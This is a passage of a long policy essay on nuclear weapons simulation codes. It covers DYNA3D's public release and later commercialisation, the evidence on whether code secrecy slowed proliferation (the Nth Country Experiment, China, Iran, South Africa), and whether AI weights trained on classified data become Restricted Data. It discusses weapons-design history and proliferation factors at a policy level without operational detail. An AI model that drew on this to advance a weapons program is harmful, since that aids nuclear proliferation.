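For a 1,000 kg car at 15 meters a second, with k = 1,000,000 newtons per meter, x is about 0.47 meters. The formula plays the role of the solver, and it is the same for a car or a bomb casing. The speed and mass belong in the input deck, and the stiffness depends on both the metal (the library) and the shape of the front end (the deck).

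### Public domain, with a lawyer's letter

Livermore publicly released a manual for DYNA3D in August 1976. Two years later someone in France asked for the source code, and according to Benson the laboratory put the code in the public domain without restrictions. France already had nuclear weapons. Benson does not say who asked or whether anyone at Livermore discussed the possible military uses.

*Preliminary User's Manuals for DYNA3D and DYNAP* (Hallquist, October 1979) carries a notice that the report is mainly for internal or limited external distribution. But the notice applies to the report, and the program itself spread widely. Users in Japan and Europe began holding seminars in 1982. When companies asked for permission to sell their own versions, a laboratory lawyer sent each of them a letter granting it, although the program was in the public domain and they did not need permission.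 Two companies began selling software based on DYNA3D, which increased interest in the free version.

By 1988 Livermore had mailed out about 600 tapes of DYNA3D and related programs. These direct releases undercut the controls at the Energy Department's software center. The department's weapons office could block a sale to Pakistan, but anyone with a free copy could still pass it on.

### From a government program to a company

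Hallquist worked on weapons and on civilian uses of DYNA3D at the same time. In 1986 the Energy Department gave him an award for contributions to the nuclear weapons program, according to the Marquis Who's Who profile *John O. Hallquist, PhD*. DYNA3D's first full-vehicle crash model dates from the same year.

That model had only 3,439 elements, but the program could already detect automatically when a surface folded onto itself. Crash simulation badly needed this because a crumpling car body constantly folds onto itself, and in many earlier programs a buckling structure could pass through itself. Hallquist and Benson added the detection routine after Benson joined Hallquist at Livermore in 1984.

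By 2005 a typical large model had 1.5 million elements, about 436 times as many. If both models covered the same car with square elements, the newer model's elements would have sides about 21 times shorter and would need time steps shorter by the same factor. The calculation would therefore take about 9,000 times as much work.

Hallquist founded Livermore Software Technology Corporation (LSTC) in 1987 to commercialize a public-domain version of DYNA3D, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Fifteen scientists, engineers to be inducted into LLNL entrepreneurs hall of fame* (2012). Accounts differ on when he left the laboratory. The University of Texas at Austin says he left in 1987, but Benson says he left at the beginning of 1989. Marquis Who's Who describes him as a 15-year employee from 1973, which fits Benson's date better, so he probably set up the company before leaving.

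Hallquist left the laboratory because he could help DYNA3D's users more easily from outside. Several hundred companies were using the code and needed support, and he had already advised about 60 companies and other organizations while working for the government. The Energy Department had encouraged this kind of consulting in the 1980s to pass technology to industry. Benson recalls that the policy then ended and that Hallquist's department became slower to approve outside work.

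LS-DYNA was more likely the most successful crash test software than the earliest, although the Computer History Museum's *Car Crash Simulation* calls it the earliest. Two other companies had sold programs based on DYNA3D before LS-DYNA existed.

### What stayed at Livermore

Engineers use DYNA3D to calculate whether an object will bend or break. It does not simulate a nuclear explosion, so it is not a weapons physics code in the sense used here. It therefore did not need weapon opacities or the approximations that designers had fitted to nuclear tests, which Younger considered the real secret of a design code.

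Its methods also came largely from published work. Benson credits the research literature for the code's treatment of materials and shock waves, and two professors, Ted Belytschko and Thomas Hughes, for much of its element technology. But according to the University of Texas, Hallquist's Livermore codes were the first to combine ordinary structural analysis with the national laboratories' hydrocodes, which are programs that simulate materials under violent shock. This combination was a general method, useful for many problems besides bombs.

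Along with the solver, the 1979 version included a library of material models and equations of state, some of them for explosives. A general model of how an explosive expands can be harmless without the constants for a particular weapon material, and Benson does not say which constants came with the program. Under the rules on decks, the dimensions and materials of the FUFO bomb would have remained secret. A car company had no use for those details, so the program was just as valuable to its new users without them.

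Livermore still restricts access to some data-rich programs. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Proprietary Software*, only the laboratory's employees and Defense Department partners can use Cheetah, which predicts how explosives perform and draws on a database of about 1,000 chemical ingredients and products.

### Two versions under different rules

Livermore stopped releasing new versions of DYNA3D into the public domain after Hallquist left. Benson gives no reason for the decision and does not connect it with proliferation or with GAO's audit of foreign access to laboratory codes, published in June 1989.

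The laboratory kept working on civilian problems for some time. Its engineering report for fiscal 1993, *Engineering Research Development and Technology*, describes a project on automatic contact in DYNA3D for vehicle crashes. The next year Livermore won a federal prize for transferring the code to industry, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Honors Gallery*. Engineering groups at over 400 US companies used the code, according to Netlib's undated listing, *DYNA3D*. Industrial use evidently continued after public-domain releases ended, whether those companies had old copies or newer ones on other terms.

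Meanwhile Livermore wrote ParaDyn, a version of DYNA3D that divides the work among many processors. It ran on the Energy Department's weapons-simulation computers and on Defense Department machines, and handled up to ten million elements, according to its manual, *Paradyn a parallel nonlinear, explicit, three-dimensional finite-element code*. LSTC instead added features that customers asked for and tried to put structures, heat, fluids and electromagnetics into one program, so that a car company could model airbags, occupants and the fuel tank together.

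| Version | Who can get it | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early public-domain DYNA3D | Anyone who can find a copy | None at release |
| ParaDyn | Livermore employees and Defense Department collaborators | Closed to other users |
| LS-DYNA | Customers of Ansys, which now owns it | A commercial license and US export rules |

Ansys' *Export Compliance* describes the company's software as dual-use, except for certain programs under the ITAR. It classifies products as EAR99, a category that usually requires no export license, unless they appear on a list of exceptions. A customer abroad would have to check that list for the version they want.

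The restrictions can also extend to training. The company CADFEM teaches people to use Ansys software, and its policy *Export Control Regulations* (2026) applies US re-export rules to its courses because the software comes from the United States.

The oldest version is therefore the least restricted. The general method cannot be the only reason for restricting ParaDyn, since anyone may publish or download that method. Livermore does not explain the restriction, but it keeps decades of later improvements within the government.

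### How much the spinoff was worth

The engineering software company Ansys agreed on September 11, 2019, to buy LSTC for $775 million (Ansys 2019). When Ansys announced on November 6 that it had completed the purchase, the price was $779.9 million, including $472.7 million in cash (Ansys). The price presumably changed because Ansys paid the rest in shares. LSTC had about 100 employees, and its customers included most of the largest automotive suppliers.

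This price measures the company's value to its buyer, not the program's value to the public. The highest public estimate is that DYNA3D and similar programs save US industry about $14 billion a year by reducing the number of crash tests. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes this figure to a study by the Council on Competitiveness, a US business group.

The $14 billion estimate is hard to reconcile with Benson's figures for one car. Ford crashed 150 prototypes of the Mondeo over five years, or 30 a year, at an average cost of $250,000 each. Conservatively, simulation could have replaced 30% of them, which Benson rounds to ten a year and $2.5 million. At that rate, saving $14 billion would require 5,600 cars in development at once. Even if a prototype cost $1 million and simulation replaced every crash, the industry would need more than 460 such projects. The estimate may count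 simulated crashes that nobody would have paid to run with real cars.

The benefit is still large. The Council on Competitiveness' *Auto Crash Safety* reports that companies had come to simulate most crash tests, which lets engineers try many more designs. Jet engine manufacturers also use the program to model bird strikes, and brewers have used it to design cans. The Federal Highway Administration's magazine published Hargrave and Smith (2001), *Using the Computer and DYNA3D to Save Lives*. But simulation had not made physical tests unnecessary by 2007, when Benson still described replacing prototype tests as a goal and said that plastics, foams and composites remained difficult to model.

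### The risk on record

The main documented concern comes from GAO's audit, in which intelligence officials claimed that sensitive countries had acquired DYNA3D because it was relevant to US weapons research. GAO could not establish whether any of these countries had used it to develop nuclear weapons.

A program that predicts whether a casing survives an impact would be useful to a weapons engineer, as Livermore's reason for writing it shows, but it would not supply nuclear material or a design for the explosive. The advantage of having the program was probably greatest in the first few years. According to Benson, commercial programs in 1979 did not use DYNA3D's method of stepping through time and could not make full use of the Cray-1 supercomputer. Once other companies had built their own versions, withholding Livermore's would have achieved much less.

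Officials would therefore have had to restrict DYNA3D early, before they could see what they were giving up. Livermore released the source code eight years before the first full-vehicle crash model, and nobody in 1978 could have produced a convincing estimate of the savings to car makers. On the available evidence, the release was a good decision. The evidence is lopsided, though, because companies advertise the benefits of their software, while a weapons program that benefited from the code would have good reason to hide it.

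### When the general model comes from outside

DYNA3D was a general tool that moved from a weapons laboratory to industry. AI models usually move the other way, because commercial developers train the general models and the laboratories bring them in. Bringing a model in is easier in one respect, since an unclassified model contains none of the laboratory's secrets when it arrives. The transfer becomes harder if the laboratory improves the model and the developer wants the improvement back.

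If Livermore corrected DYNA3D's contact routine while working on a bomb, an engineer could remove any weapon data from the new code and test the routine on a car door. But fine-tuning a model on classified reports may spread the improvement and the secrets through the same weights.

A clean separation would therefore have to begin before the classified training. The laboratory would keep an untouched copy of the developer's weights on an unclassified network and record all the data used to train each later version. If it found a better training method during the classified work, it would apply that method to the untouched copy, using only unclassified data, and return that version rather than try to remove classified information from the classified weights.

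The method could still carry information. Suppose the laboratory tries 1,024 combinations of training settings and tells the developer which one did best on a classified test. That choice conveys at most 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024, while a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each holds 1.6 trillion bits. The small number is reassuring, but 10 bits could still matter, because the valuable part of a weapons code can be the right choice among many public approximations. It would be safer to repeat all 1,024 trials on an unclassified test and report which combination did best there. If the settings helped only with weapons problems, the developer would have no legitimate need for them.

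Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's ALE3D simulates explosions, impacts and other violent processes. The full version is available only to Energy and Defense Department laboratories and their contractors, but US companies and academics can already license a special version, ALE3D4I. Under an earlier offer, *Technology Business Opportunity ALE3D for Industry ALE3D4I*, they would run it on the laboratory's computers. An AI developer's staff could likewise start by testing the returned model on an unclassified laboratory server before receiving the weights.

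The people involved also need to be separated. By 2007 Livermore no longer allowed its engineers to consult for LSTC, because of possible conflicts of interest. A further problem would arise if a developer's employee helped fine-tune a model on classified data, then returned to the company and suggested a change to its next commercial model. Reviewers would need to know whether the idea came from public work or from the classified runs, and the employee might not be sure.

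## Did keeping codes secret slow proliferation?

Defenders of secrecy argue that a state without US design codes took longer to get a nuclear weapon, tested more, or built a worse weapon than it would have with the codes. Nobody can observe what would have happened if that state had had them. A state that built a bomb without the codes might have finished five years sooner with them, while a state that took 20 years might have taken just as long.

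Most of the public evidence also concerns blueprints, test data or computers, so it bears on codes only indirectly.

### Why the delay is hard to measure

There are few cases to compare. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having them. A tenth, South Africa, built some and gave them up. All of these countries keep most of their design records secret. Britain is an imperfect comparison. The United States began sharing weapon designs with it in 1958, but Britain had already tested a hydrogen bomb by then, so its later progress reflects its own ability as well as American help.

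A weapons program also needs fissile material, which usually means years of building reactors or enrichment plants. If one team produces the material in F years while another finishes the design in D years, the weapon is ready after the longer of the two, max(F, D). With F = 10 and D = 4, a code that cuts the design work to two years saves no time, because the material still takes ten years. With F = 3, the same code shortens the program from four years to three. To estimate how much a code sped up a program, a historian therefore needs to know what else was holding the program up, as well as how much design work the code saved.

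Politics matters at least as much. GAO's *Controlling Exports of Dual-Use, Nuclear-Related Equipment* (1983) cites a 1977 estimate by a forerunner of the Energy Department that at least 30 nations could produce a nuclear device within ten years of deciding to. Six countries had acknowledged a nuclear explosion by 1983, and only Pakistan and North Korea have joined them since. Most of the capable countries evidently never decided to build a weapon, and the secrecy of American codes probably had little influence on that.

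The 1997 Department of Energy review group concluded that classification "may delay, but cannot prevent" a first weapon, and that it can significantly raise the cost and time of developing better ones. Its members had seen the classified record, so their opinion deserves weight. But the unclassified report does not estimate the delay in years. The group also warned that estimates of how long a rival needs to rediscover a technique can be misleading, because a methodical investigator may miss it for a long time and a clever one may find a different, cheaper route.

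### Three physicists without secrets

The first nuclear weapons required very little computing by later standards. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) includes a secondhand account of the physicist Richard Feynman remembering the early Los Alamos computer as a room full of young women with desk calculators. The laboratory also used punched-card machines, but any country starting today has far more computing power. So modern codes are not necessary for a first weapon. They might still have saved time, since wartime Los Alamos made up for its lack of computers with many of the world's best physicists.

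In the spring of 1964, Livermore picked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to find out whether a few capable people could design a credible nuclear explosive from unclassified sources. The project was called the "Nth Country Experiment", after the question analysts were then asking about which countries would get the bomb next. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

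The rules called for a weapon that would noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations if the nation built a few. The physicists could ask for unclassified computing help, and a committee of Livermore staff told them how their proposed experiments would have turned out. All these exchanges were in writing, so that nobody could give away a secret by a facial expression. The three also tried to avoid accidental hints. Selden left when he heard a colleague next door say "detonation" while drawing on a blackboard.

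The physicists needed Q clearances because any design they produced would be classified from the moment they created it, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project. They submitted their final report in December 1966 after about three person-years of work, and the committee "tested" the design on paper in April 1967.

The design was too big for a missile, but an airplane or truck could have carried it. Dobson later recalled being told that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Livermore told the officials it briefed that the experiment had been a success, and treated that as unclassified, although the government has blacked out the official conclusions and the Nuclear Museum describes the results as unknown.

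### How much codes would have saved them

By December 1965, the team had a complete early design and had begun further calculations that it expected to take a month or two. The calculations took most of 1966 and led, the physicists wrote, to "a completely new level of understanding". If the physicists had known how long the calculations would take, they would have submitted a design based on their earlier understanding.

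The time Selden and Dobson spent gives a rough idea of how much secrecy slowed them. Selden worked full time that year and Dobson half time, for a total of 1.5 person-years, including about 0.5 spent writing the report. If Livermore's codes had made everything but the report unnecessary, they would have saved one person-year, or about eight months at the rate they were working. The codes might also have shortened the earlier phase, but some of the work in 1966 would have been necessary anyway.

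Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked the design with codes the team did not have. They disagreed with two of the team's figures and thought its confidence in the yield was unwarranted. The figures are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell how large the errors were or in which direction. But if Dobson was told the truth when he heard that the design would explode, better codes would mainly have improved the team's prediction of the yield.

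The experiment left out the hardest parts of a real program. The designers did not have to produce the plutonium, and the rules let them assume that any material could be made into any shape. Frank includes an estimate of $60 million for the plutonium plants and about $10 million a year to run them, with several hundred staff, whereas the design work took three person-years.

The participants were also not typical physicists. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. He also argued that a stolen blueprint conveys some basic facts, but that understanding is much harder to pass on. The National Security Archive connects this with tacit knowledge, the skills people learn through practice and from colleagues. In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham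 Spinardi made the best-known case that tacit knowledge is important in weapon design.

If they are right, a country with a stolen code but no experienced designers would get less from it than Livermore does. But the experiment also shows how much three able newcomers could learn from the open literature in under three years, without talking to an expert. A poorer country with weaker scientists would presumably take longer, so it might gain more from a finished code.

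It is fairly certain that a country can build a first crude weapon without US codes. It is much less certain how many months or years the codes would save, but they will often save no time because obtaining the fissile material takes longer than designing the weapon.

### South Africa and Iran

South Africa is the best real example of a country that built simple weapons without American codes. It made six, using highly enriched uranium and the simpler "gun" method of assembly, and never exploded one. It dismantled them around 1990 and disclosed the program in 1993. By most accounts, how fast the program moved depended largely on its supply of enriched uranium.

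Dobson and Selden said they chose a plutonium design partly because it interested them more, and that they could have submitted a gun design, which was easier, much sooner. Eby and Germain pointed out that a government might prefer quick results. South Africa's choice of a gun design fits that comment well.

The South African case is weaker evidence about whether secrecy affected the quality of the weapons. A government that has no good codes and doesn't want to test may choose a heavy, wasteful design because it can trust that design to work. The program is then not delayed, but the country has a worse weapon than it might have had. It is hard for anyone outside South Africa to say whether its leaders would have wanted a more advanced weapon if the calculations had been available.

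Iran provides some evidence that countries value computer modeling when they cannot test openly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which had reported on Iranian modeling in 2011, assessed in December 2015 that Iran had modeled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. The agency called the calculations incomplete and fragmented, and noted that some of the hydrodynamic modeling could apply to conventional explosives. It judged that Iran's weapons work as a whole had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some relevant skills.

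These findings show that somebody in Iran thought modeling was worth doing, but they don't show that better codes would have produced a weapon sooner. The calculations may look fragmented because the scientists lacked good software, because the program had shrunk after Iran's leaders suspended it in 2003, or because the inspectors saw only part of the work. The agency's findings don't establish which explanation is correct. Iran's scientists could also have used open codes or leaked copies for some of the calculations.

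### China and the Cox Committee

An advanced weapon is a different problem. A designer who wants a small, light warhead has less room for error, and must know more exactly how each stage will behave. Dobson and Selden thought their fission design credible without a test but saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". (They added that they had been about as unsure about fission weapons at the beginning, so further study might change their minds.)

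Designers can learn from tests much of what they would otherwise learn from a code. In December 1966 Dobson and his colleagues wrote that China might test a thermonuclear weapon within about a year. China did so in June 1967, less than three years after its first nuclear explosion. It had received Soviet help in the 1950s, but it had no official access to American codes. Secrecy may have slowed the Chinese program at that stage, but not by decades.

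The argument about China's later warheads is harder to settle. In May 1999, a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on seven US warheads, including every type then on American ballistic missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee said the thefts gave China design information "on a par with our own" and let its program move from 1950s technology to modern designs in a handful of years.

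The committee was more cautious about codes, saying that China could reduce its need for testing if it stole US test codes, models and data and ran them on the American supercomputers it had already imported.

W. K. H. Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, replied that the committee had not supported most of its accusations and had either exaggerated the effect of the losses or not stated it. If China did deploy new weapons, he wrote, nobody could judge how much they owed to spying, to publications and to China's own scientists. Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, answered that the important findings rested almost entirely on classified information. If so, readers without a clearance cannot check them.

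The best public evidence is probably the damage assessment that US intelligence agencies completed a month before the committee published its report. Weapons scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia took part, and an independent panel reviewed the result. CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) concludes that spying "probably accelerated" China's development of future weapons by helping it concentrate on critical paths and avoid less promising designs. Stephen Younger argued similarly in the Wen Ho Lee case that much of a code's value lies in knowing which approaches work.

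The agencies could not measure how much the losses had sped up China's program. China had also learned from conferences, declassified documents, the press and its own research, and the CIA statement says that nobody could determine how much each source had contributed. A senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the experts did not know whether China had obtained documents or only heard careless remarks by American scientists. Even the Cox Committee admitted that assessing the effect was complicated, according to a commentary from the Independent Institute.

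The stolen information had not yet changed China's arsenal either. The agencies saw no new nuclear weapons deployed by 1999, and the reviewers still found "major gaps" in the program, according to the Arms Control Association's *Introductory Note From the Damage Assessment Review Panel*.

A presidential advisory board led by former Senator Warren Rudman also agreed with the intelligence agencies. It rejected both the view that China had learned very little and the view that China had nearly duplicated the most advanced American warhead. China denied stealing anything and said it had mastered small warheads on its own.

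The published findings of the damage assessment don't mention simulation codes. In the clearest public case of China learning about American simulation, the information came from conversation. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, admitted in 1997 that he had told Chinese weapons scientists in 1985 about using lasers to imitate thermonuclear explosions and about problems in US simulations of weapon tests. The government had declassified the laser information in 1993, and it never charged him with espionage.

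The evidence on advanced weapons therefore supports the view that secrecy slowed proliferation, though by an unmeasured amount. If stolen design information accelerated China's program, keeping the rest secret probably slowed it. Codes fitted to more than a thousand tests would plausibly have helped China too, perhaps by letting its designers skip some tests. But this is an inference from other secrets, and any specific estimate of the delay in years would be hard to defend.

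### The dispute over supercomputers

Lacking either a weapons code or the computer to run it can slow a rival, and the United States tried to control both. In 1983 GAO called computers "essential to designing nuclear weapons" because they let designers assess a weapon without exploding it. Yet computers and related equipment made up about $1.3 billion of the $1.5 billion in exports that officials reviewed for nuclear risks and licensed in the year to June 1982.

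Foreign competitors sold similar equipment and might attach no conditions, so US officials often preferred to let an American company sell a computer on condition that the buyer used it only for civilian work. This was sensible if the buyer kept its promise, but the government had few ways to check.

The argument intensified in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration let companies export faster computers with less licensing. Manufacturers said buyers could get comparable machines elsewhere. Opponents feared that foreign weapons laboratories would buy the exports, and Russian weapons laboratories did obtain American computers. In 1997 Congress required companies to notify the government before selling machines above a certain speed to countries such as Russia, China and India.

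Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had visited the Chinese weapons program, gave opponents of these sales some evidence, although he disputed the Cox Committee's account of spying. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said Chinese scientists had told him that they began research on miniaturized warheads in the 1970s, but that a lack of supercomputers kept them from succeeding until a test on September 25, 1992.

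If this is accurate, weak computers held China back for more than a decade. But scientists accused of relying on stolen designs had a motive to say that their problem had been hardware. China also overcame the problem before Congress tightened the rules.

The manufacturers' side also had a strong technical point. American designers had developed the W88, the most advanced US submarine warhead, using computers much weaker than those on the open market by 1999. A country with equally good codes and test data would not have needed the newest machines.

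The value of withholding a computer also falls quickly. Suppose the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and export controls limit a country to machines a quarter as fast as the best ones. A factor of four is two doublings, so the country is three years behind. It can shorten the delay by connecting several slower machines or letting a calculation run four times as long. Faster computers don't make up for missing corrections fitted to nuclear tests, because they can't supply the measurements those corrections require.

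Supercomputer controls may therefore have delayed some calculations when only a few companies made the fastest machines. By the late 1990s, keeping the codes and test data secret probably did more to slow proliferation than restricting computers of ordinary commercial speed.

### Upkeep without testing

Codes are also the main tool for assessing aging weapons without nuclear tests, work known as stockpile stewardship. Congress evidently thought this knowledge was worth keeping from China. For fiscal 1998, it barred the Energy Department from spending money on cooperation with China in stockpile stewardship, and it made the ban permanent the next year.

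China stopped testing in July 1996. Some observers suspected that it could now simulate explosions well enough to do without tests, and others speculated that it had received test data from Russia or France. If another country did supply such data, American secrecy would have had less effect. The 1997 Department of Energy review group thought that knowledge gained from nuclear tests could stay protected for a long time, particularly if all the nuclear powers agreed to keep the same things secret.

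A country may need less simulation than the United States uses. It could keep rebuilding a tested design as exactly as possible and replace old parts before they change much. This might be expensive, and some of the original materials may no longer be available, but it would reduce the number of changes scientists had to assess by calculation. An American code would also fit American weapons best, and its corrections could be misleading for a Chinese or Pakistani design that behaves differently.

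Good codes probably matter more for maintaining weapons than for building a first one, because a country that no longer tests has no other way to predict the full explosion. But there is almost no public evidence that lacking American codes has made another country's weapons less reliable. Governments do not announce such problems, and without tests they may not know about them.

### No general rate of delay for weights

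The same uncertainty applies to the weights of a model trained on weapons knowledge. An official who wants to classify the weights can reasonably argue that secrecy may slow some countries at some stages, but the history of weapons codes doesn't support a specific estimate, such as a five-year delay.

How much the weights would help depends largely on who gets them. A group with no fissile material would gain little from faster design work, unless the model also helped it produce the material. A country that already has the material and a few good physicists might save some months on a crude weapon. A country that has working weapons and wants smaller ones could gain more, particularly if training on American test data had taught the model which approaches fail.

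For AI models, researchers could at least measure directly how access affects design work. The Nth Country Experiment showed that three people could design a weapon without secret information, but Livermore never gave a second team its codes to see how much faster it would be. A laboratory could now randomly assign newcomers to teams with and without a particular model and compare how long the teams took.

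Repeating the original task with ten teams in each of two groups, at three person-years a team, would take 60 person-years, and every successful design would be Restricted Data. Smaller tasks from the same kind of work, such as finding the error in a transport calculation, would be cheaper and safer to study. Those studies would measure how much time a model saves a designer, but someone would still have to judge whether design was what delayed the program.

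## When model weights would count as Restricted Data

US agencies already run commercial AI models on classified computers, and the Pentagon reportedly plans to train some on classified data. No official ruling on whether weights can be Restricted Data appears to be public, although a classified one could exist. The law firm Paul, Weiss finds no overarching federal regulations even for AI models in general.

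### Models on classified computers

In 2025 Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and began running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the three weapons laboratories, says they all share the machine for work such as studying how plutonium ages (NNSA, 2025). NNSA does not mention training the models on classified data.

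In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud service, built with Amazon Web Services, that is the first authorized to process Secret Restricted Data across the weapons complex (NNSA, 2026). It will host NNSA's early work for the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. The authorization covers the computers but does not settle whether a model becomes Restricted Data by running on them.

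The Pentagon uses commercial models with other kinds of classified information. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have agreed to let it use their AI on classified networks, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*.

### Running a model and training it

Running a model on classified inputs doesn't change its weights, but training does. Suppose a toy model has a single weight, its estimate of μ for the shielding material, which starts at the published 0.50 per cm. A user types in the classified value, 0.52, and asks how much radiation gets through 10 cm. The model answers 0.55%, and its weight is still 0.50. The secret is now in the conversation and any log of it, which staff can lock up or delete.

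If a laboratory instead trains the model on the classified value, and each step moves the weight halfway to the target, the weight goes to 0.51, then 0.515, then 0.5175. After ten steps it is 0.51998. Anyone who gets the file can read the classified value from it, even if the original document stays secure.

Sandia built its internal chatbot, SandiaAI Chat, to stay on the safer side of this line. Employees may ask it sensitive unclassified questions, but it cannot learn from them, according to AFCEA's *Sandia National Laboratories Develops Generative AI Platform*.

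The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarizes a plan that MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026. Companies would train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centers. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would rarely see any of it. Officials wanted to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. The examples of classified data were surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which would normally be national security information, not Restricted Data.

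Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, saw a risk that a model shared across the Defense Department could expose secrets to people without the right clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

Training on classified data would also make it harder to change suppliers. In September 2026, an official said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to those of other companies (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the old models had processed classified data but not been trained on it, the Pentagon could drop them without leaving classified weights behind.

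### The laboratories' shared model

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have trained a prototype language model together without exchanging their data. Each laboratory trains a copy on its own files and sends out only the weights. Software averages the three sets and returns the result for another round. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* calls the model Chandler.

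The slides in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) list several open models as starting points, the largest with 70 billion weights. The training data included recent scientific papers and "actual data from three labs", about 150 million tokens (pieces of text) at Sandia alone.

Neither Carlson nor Sandia Lab News gives a classification level for the laboratories' data, though Carlson calls such data proprietary. Si Hammond, a program director at NNSA, told Sandia Lab News that the agency "is going to need" the ability to train models on classified datasets. He was evidently describing a future need, so the prototype probably used sensitive but unclassified files.

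Averaging the weights does not remove what the model learned from the data. Suppose all three laboratories start with the one-weight model at 0.50. Los Alamos trains its copy to 0.53, and the others leave theirs unchanged. The average is 0.51, and anyone who knows the other two values can calculate 3 × 0.51 − 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.53. In one of the two methods Carlson describes, a central server receives each laboratory's weights separately, so its operator could see the 0.53 directly. Recovering a document from billions of real weights is far harder, but Sandia Lab News lists preventing the model from memorizing the shared data as ongoing research.

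Carlson's stated aim is to share the model without sharing the data, because the data are hard to move but the knowledge in them is useful. This works for proprietary files if the owners agree, but it would not avoid classification, because the regulation protects facts and knowledge in any medium.

### Born secret and The Progressive

The born secret doctrine covers even the work of people who have never seen a classified document. Congress established the Restricted Data category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which continued the Manhattan Project's strict controls, according to *Security Classification of Information*. The government's best-known attempt to enforce the doctrine against a private author was its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin.

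The magazine's editors had asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken a few undergraduate science courses, to write about government secrecy. He spent six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials and visiting weapons plants and museums, then drafted an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), the department found out after a student reviewing the draft gave it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens failed to talk the editors out of printing it and sent it to the department's classification officials. The editors then submitted the final version themselves and asked the department to check its accuracy.

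On March 8, 1979, the government asked a federal court to stop publication, and the court issued a temporary order the next day. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government conceded that the underlying information was public. It argued that the danger lay in revealing "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge granted a preliminary injunction with some apprehension.

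The restraint lasted half a year, which DeVolpi and colleagues call the longest in American history. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the government can silence someone who has worked only from public sources.

DeVolpi and his three co-authors, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory, had reviewed the draft and later advised the defense. They found that it contained serious technical errors and lacked the sizes, proportions and precise shapes a builder would need. They thought a country starting from the article would still need a multibillion-dollar development program. Most of them saw no harm in publication, but George Stanford worried that it might take away some of the bomb's mystique and prompt someone to begin work on one.

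If the government's argument was right, a model could produce Restricted Data by combining the right ideas, even without giving any dimensions. Readers also learned from the lawsuit that the government thought something in the article was worth protecting. A lawsuit over a published model would reveal the same concern about the model, and people who already had copies could search them for the secret.

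### Five possible tests

Officials could adapt several existing rules into tests for whether a file of weights is Restricted Data, or whether staff must treat it as such. Each test below is based on a different reason.

- Origin: someone used Restricted Data to train the model.
- Recoverable content: a person with the weights could get Restricted Data back out of them.
- Capability: the model can produce Restricted Data, whether or not it ever contained any.
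- Compilation: the training combined unclassified items into something sensitive enough to classify.
- Blanket marking: the file is on a system that handles Restricted Data, and nobody has shown that it is less sensitive.

| Test | Unchanged commercial model on a classified network | Model fine-tuned on classified reports | Small network that imitates a weapons code | Public model that infers a secret |
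| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | No, unless its public training data contained secrets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recoverable content | Probably not | Depends on what it memorized | Almost certainly | Unclear |
| Capability | Depends on the model | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Compilation | Unlikely | Possible, but seldom needed | Not needed | Possible |
| Blanket marking | Yes, for the copy on the network | Yes | Yes | No |

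### An unchanged commercial model

When Los Alamos copies a commercial model onto Venado, blanket marking makes that copy classified by default, while the company's identical file stays unclassified. The laboratory can easily show that the two files are the same by comparing their checksums, short numbers that almost certainly differ if the files differ at all. If the checksums match, the weights contain no information from the classified network. The laboratory has little reason to send the file back, because the company already has it.

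Publication does not declassify a secret, so training data drawn from much of the internet may include leaked or mistakenly released weapons data. Under a strict reading of the origin test, one page of such data would make the company's own weights Restricted Data. The company could not find the page, because its engineers are not allowed to see the classification guides. In practice, the test would have to cover only data that someone had already identified as classified.

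Under the capability test, the company's copy of the weights would become Restricted Data as soon as the model could work out a classified fact. Most of the people who built the model would then need clearances to access that copy. Officials have not treated simulation codes this way. MCNP remains unclassified even though it can calculate classified results from a classified input deck. The old rule against identifying an open transport code as useful for weapon design comes closer to a capability test, but it depends on an official statement rather than on what the code can do.

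### A model fine-tuned on classified reports

The origin test is easiest to apply to a model that a laboratory has itself fine-tuned, because the laboratory has a record of the training data. The test is also very broad, since one Secret sentence in that data would make the whole model Secret. The 1997 review of classification proposed a similarly broad rule for codes, which would classify any new code adjusted to fit nuclear tests, however small the adjustment.

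If the laboratory later wants to use the model on an unclassified network, officials would have to consider whether anyone could recover the secrets. The evidence on memorization is relevant, but less helpful than people imply when they quote a single number from it.

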